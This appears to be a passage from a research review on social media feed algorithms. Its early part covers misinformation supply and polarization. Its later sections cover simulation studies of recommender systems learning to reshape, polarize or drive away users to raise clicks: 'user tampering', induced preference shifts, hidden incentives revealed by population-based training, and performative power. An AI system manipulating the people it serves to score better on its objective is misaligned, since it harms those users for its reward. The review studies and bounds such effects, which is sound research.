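Users leaving a platform could also divide people in a way that no experiment within one platform would detect. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news*, a study of seven platforms, found that conservative and liberal news each get more engagement on platforms where most content shares their leaning. If liberals move to one site and conservatives to another, the users of each site may become more alike while liberals and conservatives across the country become more separated.

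### How people who post adapt

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that most of these studies address only half of the question. Ranking gives some messages more reach than others, and the people who post notice what does well and make more of it. Over time, this changes what is available to read. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment" and says it can therefore seriously harm the supply of information even when short-term persuasion is weak.

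Suppose that 5% of the posts on a site were misleading before it introduced ranking, and that the share is now 15% because posters have since learned to write more of them. A user with a chronological feed sees 15%, and a user with a ranked feed sees perhaps 18%. An experiment that compares the two would measure a difference of three percentage points. It would miss the ten-point increase since ranking was introduced, because that increase affects both groups.

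The logic is sound. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, for example, uses a model to show how a feedback loop between users' behaviour and ranking could amplify misinformation. But Clementson's article is a commentary, and there is much less direct evidence on how posters respond to ranking.

The best-supported step is that people learn from the reactions they get. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, report that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. In their studies, adding a reward for accuracy reduced misinformation without reducing engagement. This supports Clementson's account of learning, but it doesn't show that recommendation algorithms cause the learning, because users would still like each other's posts on a site with no ranking.

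The seven-platform study found that, on every platform, users' posts of lower-quality news got more engagement on average than their own posts of higher-quality news. This held even on platforms without ranking algorithms, which suggests that readers' preferences may be responsible. Posters on a chronological site would learn much the same lesson about what gets engagement. Ranking may reinforce that lesson by giving popular posts extra reach, but the study doesn't show by how much.

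The supply of posts on a platform can shift within a few years, as it did on Twitter. According to Tech Policy Press' *What are the politics of a platform*, Democrats used to outnumber Republicans there by about 20 percentage points and to post much more. The two parties are now nearly equal in number, and conservatives are slightly more active. PsyPost's *Elon Musk's Twitter takeover triggered academic exodus, study suggests* reports that academics also became less active after the takeover, and that those with verified accounts were especially likely to post less new material. But many of these people were probably reacting to Musk or to other users rather than to the ranking.

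Some posters didn't change how much they posted when their audience changed. Columbia Business School's *Elon Musk and Twitter* reports that average daily engagement with each fact-checker's account fell from 76.9 in early 2022 to 36.9 a year later. The researchers checked samples of the outlets they studied and found no change in the number of posts. Organizations whose job is to publish may adapt more slowly than people who post for attention, so a fall in engagement isn't by itself evidence that accounts are posting less.

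A better test would follow the same accounts before and after a known change in ranking. X may have made such a test possible in July 2026, when it changed how predicted replies count in its ranking, according to the former head of product quoted by Engadget. If provocative posts lost reach and the accounts that specialized in them then wrote fewer, that would be the response Clementson describes. Facebook's emergency measures in 2020 also changed ranking, but Bagchi and colleagues measured views of news links rather than what people wrote.

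In Programmable Mutter's *We're getting the social media crisis wrong*, the political scientist Henry Farrell goes further than Clementson. He argues that the main harm of social media is that they distort the public's collective understanding, rather than that they lead individuals to believe false things. He asks readers to treat this with some scepticism, since it rests partly on his own reading of social theory. Some of it is testable. To check whether feeds make extreme views look common, researchers could ask people how many of their fellow citizens hold those views and compare the answers with the real numbers.

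None of these arguments shows that the long-run effect is large. Short experiments also can't rule out slow effects of television, school textbooks or chronological feeds, but that isn't evidence that all of them have transformed public opinion. An unmeasured effect could be large, small or zero, or the opposite of what people fear. A case for a large effect needs evidence about the size of the weekly effect and how slowly it fades, or about how much ranking has changed the people who post.

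The longer studies mostly find small effects, such as the modest shift among Twitter users. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) analysed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is evidence against the idea that heavy users come to believe more misinformation over time. It can't settle Clementson's question, because a change in supply that also reached light users through friends and the news would be hard to detect in such data.

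A platform could get closer to an answer by changing the feeds of whole towns, so that the experiment included neighbours' influence on one another, but the estimates would be much less precise. Suppose researchers surveyed 1,000 people in each of 200 towns, gave half the towns a new feed, and found that 2% of the variation in opinion lay between towns. Those 200,000 people would provide only as much information as about 9,500 people assigned individually, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.06 standard deviations before any adjustment for earlier answers. Even this experiment would largely miss how people who post for a national audience respond, since a change in 100 towns would barely alter which of their posts did well.

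## How much a recommender could gain by changing its users

A platform may change its users a great deal and gain nothing from it. Russell's claim that a system rewarded for clicks will make people more predictable assumes that the system gains from doing so. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study how much it could gain.

### What the incentive consists of

Suppose a platform introduces a new recommender, and a year later the average user watches 70 minutes a day instead of 60. The recommender may be better at finding what people like, or it may have changed what they like. Telling these explanations apart requires four numbers, but the platform has only two of them, the 60 and the 70.

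| Minutes watched per day | Users as they were | Users after a year of the new recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Old recommender | 60 | 63 |
| New recommender | 66 | 70 |

Moving down a column changes only the recommender, so it shows the value of better matching. Moving along a row changes only the users, which adds 4 minutes in the bottom row.

The incentive to reshape users is the largest gain of this kind that the recommender could bring about:

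$$\text{incentive} = \max_{u'} V(m,u') - V(m,u)$$

Here $V$ is what the platform is trying to maximize, $m$ is how it matches items to people, $u$ is its users' current state, and $u'$ is any state its recommendations could bring them to. The incentive can't be negative, because the platform can leave users as they are.

A recommender will learn to act on this incentive only under three conditions:

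- Its recommendations have to move users.
- The movement has to raise its objective. A user who becomes easier to predict but visits half as often is probably a loss.
- Its training has to reward effects that arrive later, since a change in taste pays off in future clicks.

There is some evidence on the second condition, and the answer depends on what the recommender is meant to maximize. At Spotify, personalized ranking raised plays most among listeners with narrow tastes, but listeners with broad tastes were more likely to subscribe. If variety itself makes people more likely to subscribe, a recommender that narrowed their tastes would gain plays and lose subscriptions.

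### Training on the next click

Engineers who want a system to take later rewards into account usually train it to maximize a discounted sum:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each $r$ is the reward from one recommendation, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next click counts, and training gives the system no direct reward for changing anybody's taste. Researchers call such a system *myopic*. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a click 100 recommendations later counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a click 1,000 recommendations later about 0.004% as much. Even training that counts later rewards may therefore give almost no weight to a change in taste that takes months.

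A myopic recommender can still change people, because showing them what they already like may strengthen that interest, much as it did in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. This change is a side effect and may or may not help the platform.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. An incentive to cause such a change is *present* if the change would improve the algorithm's performance. It is *revealed* if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. An algorithm can still cause the change by accident when the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences as they are, because people should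 be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

A myopic recommender may still meet the third condition. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the previous round.

| Reward | Defects now | Cooperates now |
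|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A program trained only on its current reward should therefore defect every time. Cooperating is like showing someone a dull article now because it will make them click more later.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each was still trained only on immediate reward. One reason is that selection came after the benefits of earlier cooperation had arrived, so it favoured learners that had cooperated.

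Companies do something similar when they run two versions of a recommender for several weeks and keep the one with more engagement. Even if every version is trained only on immediate behaviour, they could still select one that had changed its users in ways that increased engagement. With two million users in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.002 standard deviations, so companies can also select for effects far smaller than outside researchers could detect.

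The comparison has two limits. A test can reward a change in users only if the benefit appears before the test ends. Also, population-based training produced cooperation in the game only when populations were large enough and selection was frequent, whereas a company typically compares a few versions over weeks.

#### A toy news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, the user's interest in that type of article goes up by 0.003, and the program then rescales all of the user's interests so that their squares add up to 1. A user who starts with an equal interest of 0.32 in all ten types would, after 100 articles of the same type, have an interest of about 0.56 in it. Each type of user also becomes more likely to return if it likes what it sees and less likely if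 it doesn't.

The recommender's only goal was to predict which article the user would choose. Over 20 runs, adding population-based training made its predictions more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps one type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience.

This second kind of change doesn't require anyone's taste to change, because a recommender can make its audience more predictable by driving away the users it predicts poorly. In the simulation, the recommender loses nothing by doing this, because one user arrives at every step no matter how many types of user have given up on the site. A real platform would lose those users' viewing time and the advertising revenue that came with it.

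Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy and found that population-based training was associated with extra change in users only above 60% accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive to change users. But accuracy is partly a result of the change, because an audience of one type is easier to predict. The comparison therefore can't show how much the change raised accuracy.

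They point out that user change is built into the simulation. It is also hard to work out how the assumed drift would affect clicks. Under the printed click formula, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 24% of the time, so the simulation presumably used a steeper version.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward over time, explicitly satisfies the third condition. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender trained this way with a myopic one, which considers only immediate reward.

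In their simulation, each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between that taste and the item the user chooses, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Most users start near 130 degrees. How consistently users choose depends on their position on the circle. A user at 80 degrees is 2.7 times as likely to choose a perfect match as an equally common item at right angles to her taste, while a user at 270 degrees is 55 times as likely. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from users whose tastes are near 270 degrees, which builds Russell's premise into the model.

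In Carroll and colleagues' model, users' tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one. When choosing a new taste, they give a weight of 0.9 to how well the expected items suit their present taste and 0.1 to how well those items would suit the new one. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences, but did not fit the weights to data on real users.

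They also trained a version of the long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users too far. The penalty compares each user's tastes with her original ones and with those she would have developed under random recommendations. These two sets of tastes also provide a different way to evaluate the items that users chose.

| Total engagement | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
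| By the user's taste at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By her original taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the taste she would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' tastes far from where they started. With their original tastes, users would on average have been indifferent to what they ended up choosing. The myopic recommender shifted their tastes in the same direction, but less.

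The penalty gives a better idea of the incentive to reshape users than the 31% does, because both recommenders changed users and planning ahead can also improve matching. Keeping users closer to the two standards reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. That left it only about 8% below the myopic recommender, so a platform in this setting could avoid the worst shifts without losing much engagement compared with an ordinary system.

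These percentages don't carry over to a real platform, because they depend on how much more predictable people are at 270 degrees than elsewhere, and Carroll and colleagues chose that difference. They say they set up the environment so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. The users also have to pick an item every time, so a recommender can't lose them by showing things they don't like yet.

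#### Polarizing users for later clicks

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a strategy they call *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender tampers if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

Their recommender shows each user 30 articles, each of which can be left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When she sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing ones is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists' chances of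 clicking don't change after they see either kind.

The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of its recommendations on left-wing and centrist articles to infer their political leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which few of them clicked on. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they had become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked.

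Whether this increases clicks depends on how strongly the user reacts, and the paper's definition of the factor requires only that its average be above 1. Suppose the recommender has already identified the user as the strongly left-wing one. If it shows her 30 left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 12. If each right-wing article raises her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 5% of its current value, making the first 12 of the 30 articles right-wing raises the expected total to about 14.1. If each raises it by only 2%, showing any right-wing articles reduces the total. The break-even point is about 2.6%, so a modest difference in how strongly people react determines whether the recommender has an incentive to polarize them.

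It is also uncertain which way users would react to opposing views. Evans and Kasirzadeh based the reaction on research in which seeing such views on social media made people more polarized. Levy's Facebook experiment found nearly the opposite. People offered news outlets from the other side became less hostile to that side than people offered outlets from their own. If real users react like Levy's participants, showing them the other side's articles would be a poor way to make them want more articles from their own side.

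In the 2023 version of the paper, the strategy hardly beat a crude alternative that made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then recommended only the source that had done best. Some of those random recommendations also polarized users by chance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of tampering, but it suggests that the deliberate part of the strategy added little. Even so, the system learned the strategy every time it was retrained, which is a good reason not to treat a small incentive as harmless. Damage to users doesn't offset even a slight gain in clicks unless somebody has included that damage in the system's objective.

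The similar result also undercuts the 2021 abstract's claim that a media recommender built solely on reinforcement learning must be either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. In this simulation, a platform could have avoided deliberate tampering without losing much.

Real platforms meet the third condition at least in part. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube, Meta and others in which reinforcement learning significantly improved deployed recommenders. A system that looks ahead may do better without changing people, by avoiding repetition or by trying unfamiliar items to learn what somebody likes, so these improvements don't show that the systems gained from changing people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

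### How far a platform can move its users

The first condition, that recommendations move users, is the easiest to measure on real platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of it:

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}\big(z(u), z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

Here $z(u)$ is some fact about user $u$ under the current system, such as the minutes he spends on political videos, and $z_f(u)$ is what it would be if the platform took action $f$. *Performative power* is the average distance between the two under whichever available action moves people most. (The paper's definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action is the strongest.)

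Performative power counts how far each user moves, in either direction. If a new ranking makes half of the users watch 10 more minutes of politics and the other half 10 fewer, average viewing stays the same, but the platform has moved each user by 10 minutes. The average effect in an experiment is a lower bound on performative power because it can hide opposite movements and because the platform may be able to take stronger actions than the one tested.

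Switching on X's algorithm raised by 5.5 percentage points the share of users who called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Leaving aside sampling error and influence between users, the algorithm must have changed the answers of at least 5.5% of the users who were switched to it. The figure would be higher if the algorithm also moved some users the other way.

Hardt and colleagues give an example from search advertising. Narayanan and Kalyanam had compared ads that narrowly won the top position with ads that narrowly missed it, so that the ads would be about equally good. Moving from second place to first added 48 clicks per 10,000 showings, raising the total from about 233 to about 281, an increase of 21%.

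Hardt and colleagues use this to conclude that the search company's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048. They assume that the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on, which seems reasonable for search. In 2024, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured the same kind of power in a randomized experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the wider field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, suggests that investigators could use the measure to judge in advance whether a platform could plausibly cause a given change, and to work out afterwards what effect its conduct had.

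A platform can have power over its users' behaviour without changing their tastes. For example, someone who clicks on the top search advertisement for running shoes instead of the second one still wants running shoes.

#### From power to profit

Hardt and colleagues also prove that a platform with little performative power can't gain much by steering people. They compare two strategies. A platform can train its model on past data and treat its users as given, or it can choose the model that will do best once users have reacted to it. If $L$ is the most that the platform's loss can change when a user's data change by one unit, then

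$$\text{loss}_{\text{past data}} \le \text{loss}_{\text{steering}} + 4LP$$

For example, if $L$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.01, steering can reduce the loss by at most 0.04. "Loss" here means prediction error, but the same distinction between learning and steering applies to clicks or revenue.

The experiments can't be used to limit the incentive, because the theorem requires an upper bound on $P$ and they provide only lower bounds. X's algorithm moved at least 5.5% of users on one question, but a different algorithm could move 20%. A large $P$ wouldn't prove that a recommender gains by steering its users either, because the theorem gives only the maximum gain.

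Competition may limit a platform's power. Hardt and colleagues analyse a simplified market in which participants adapt to a classifier to get a favourable decision, as video creators might adapt to a ranking. When two firms in this market offer perfect substitutes, neither has any performative power at equilibrium. Social media platforms are far from perfect substitutes, since a user who leaves one can't take all her friends along.

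A platform could also make behaviour more predictable through its creators. It could reward channels for consistency, so that their audiences become easier to forecast. The platform would then gain from changing what people watch, without having to change any viewer's taste.

### When a shift makes people harder to predict

Russell's argument is about how predictable users are, and a measured shift in opinion may make them less predictable. The usual score for predictions of yes-or-no events is *log loss*. If a model gives a probability $q$ to what happens, its loss is $-\ln q$, measured in nats. The loss is small for a confident correct prediction (0.01 nats at 99%) and large for a confident wrong one (4.6 nats if the model gave the actual outcome 1%).

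If a model knows only that a share $p$ of people will say yes, the best it can do is to predict $p$ for everybody. Its average loss is then

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.69 nats, and falls to 0 as the share approaches 0% or 100%.

| Share who say yes | Lowest average log loss from the share alone |
|---|---|
| 19.6% → 25.2% (the Trump question on X) | 0.49 → 0.56 |
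| 20% → 10% (invented) | 0.50 → 0.33 |

The algorithm on X changed people's answers, but it moved the share giving a particular answer closer to 50%, so guesses based on that share alone would be less accurate than before. A shift of similar size away from 50% would have made them more accurate. The size of a shift therefore doesn't show whether people's answers became easier or harder to predict.

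The calculation is only an illustration, because X predicts engagement rather than survey answers, and it uses personal data, which can reverse the result. Suppose that everybody has a 20% chance of clicking on a certain kind of post, so the best possible loss is 0.50 nats. Later, a quarter of the users always click and the rest never do. For predictions based only on the overall click rate, the best possible loss rises to 0.56, but a platform that can tell the two groups apart can now predict every click, with a loss of 0. This is the sort of change that Russell has in mind, and a comparison of average opinion could miss it or get its direction wrong.

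Greater predictability doesn't necessarily bring more profit either, because it helps a recommender only when it makes it easier to find something the user will choose. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worthless to an advertiser. In the second row of the table, if the yeses were clicks, the platform would make better predictions but get half as many clicks.

The theorem about steering can also be loose under log loss. If a model keeps its predictions between 1% and 99%, changing a single answer can change its loss by up to 4.6 nats, so $L$ is at least 4.6. Even if $P$ were only 0.055, the theorem would allow a gain of up to 1.0 nats, which is more than the entire loss from predicting 50% every time.

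### What engagement experiments can and can't bound

Engagement is closer to what platforms want, and several experiments have measured it. Switching on X's algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and two months of improvements at Netflix increased viewing by 0.37%. In the table of viewing minutes, each experiment compares the top left corner with the bottom right. The people with the better recommender had also seen its recommendations for weeks, so the measured increase combines any gain from changed users with the gain from better matching.

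On X, part of the gain may also come from accounts that people followed while the algorithm was on. A well-chosen account can improve a user's feed for months, so the platform can gain from a lasting change in their behaviour even if their tastes stay the same.

If Netflix's newer versions matched people with titles at least as well as the frozen one, any change they caused in users accounts for at most the 0.37% total, and possibly none of it. But this limit applies only to what those updates achieved within 60 days. Netflix wasn't trying to find the most profitable way to change its subscribers, and the frozen recommender may have been changing them too.

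A platform could measure how much it gains by changing its users if it added a second stage to an ordinary experiment. After several months with different recommenders, both groups would get the same one. That recommender would have to use only data from before the experiment, because otherwise it might have more information about one group. If the people who had used the newer recommender still watched more, their tastes or habits must have changed in a way that benefits the platform. The follow-up to Spotify's podcast experiment came closest to this. The effects faded, which suggests that personalization had created little lasting value, but users had received the recommendations for only two weeks.

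Researchers have therefore measured how position affects clicks, some short-term shifts in opinion, and the total gain in engagement from particular changes in ranking. They can put a lower bound on how much a platform can change its users. With the assumption about matching, they can also put an upper bound on how much of a particular gain came from changing users. They don't know how much a given change in taste is worth to a platform, or how much a recommender could add to that value by pursuing such changes for years.
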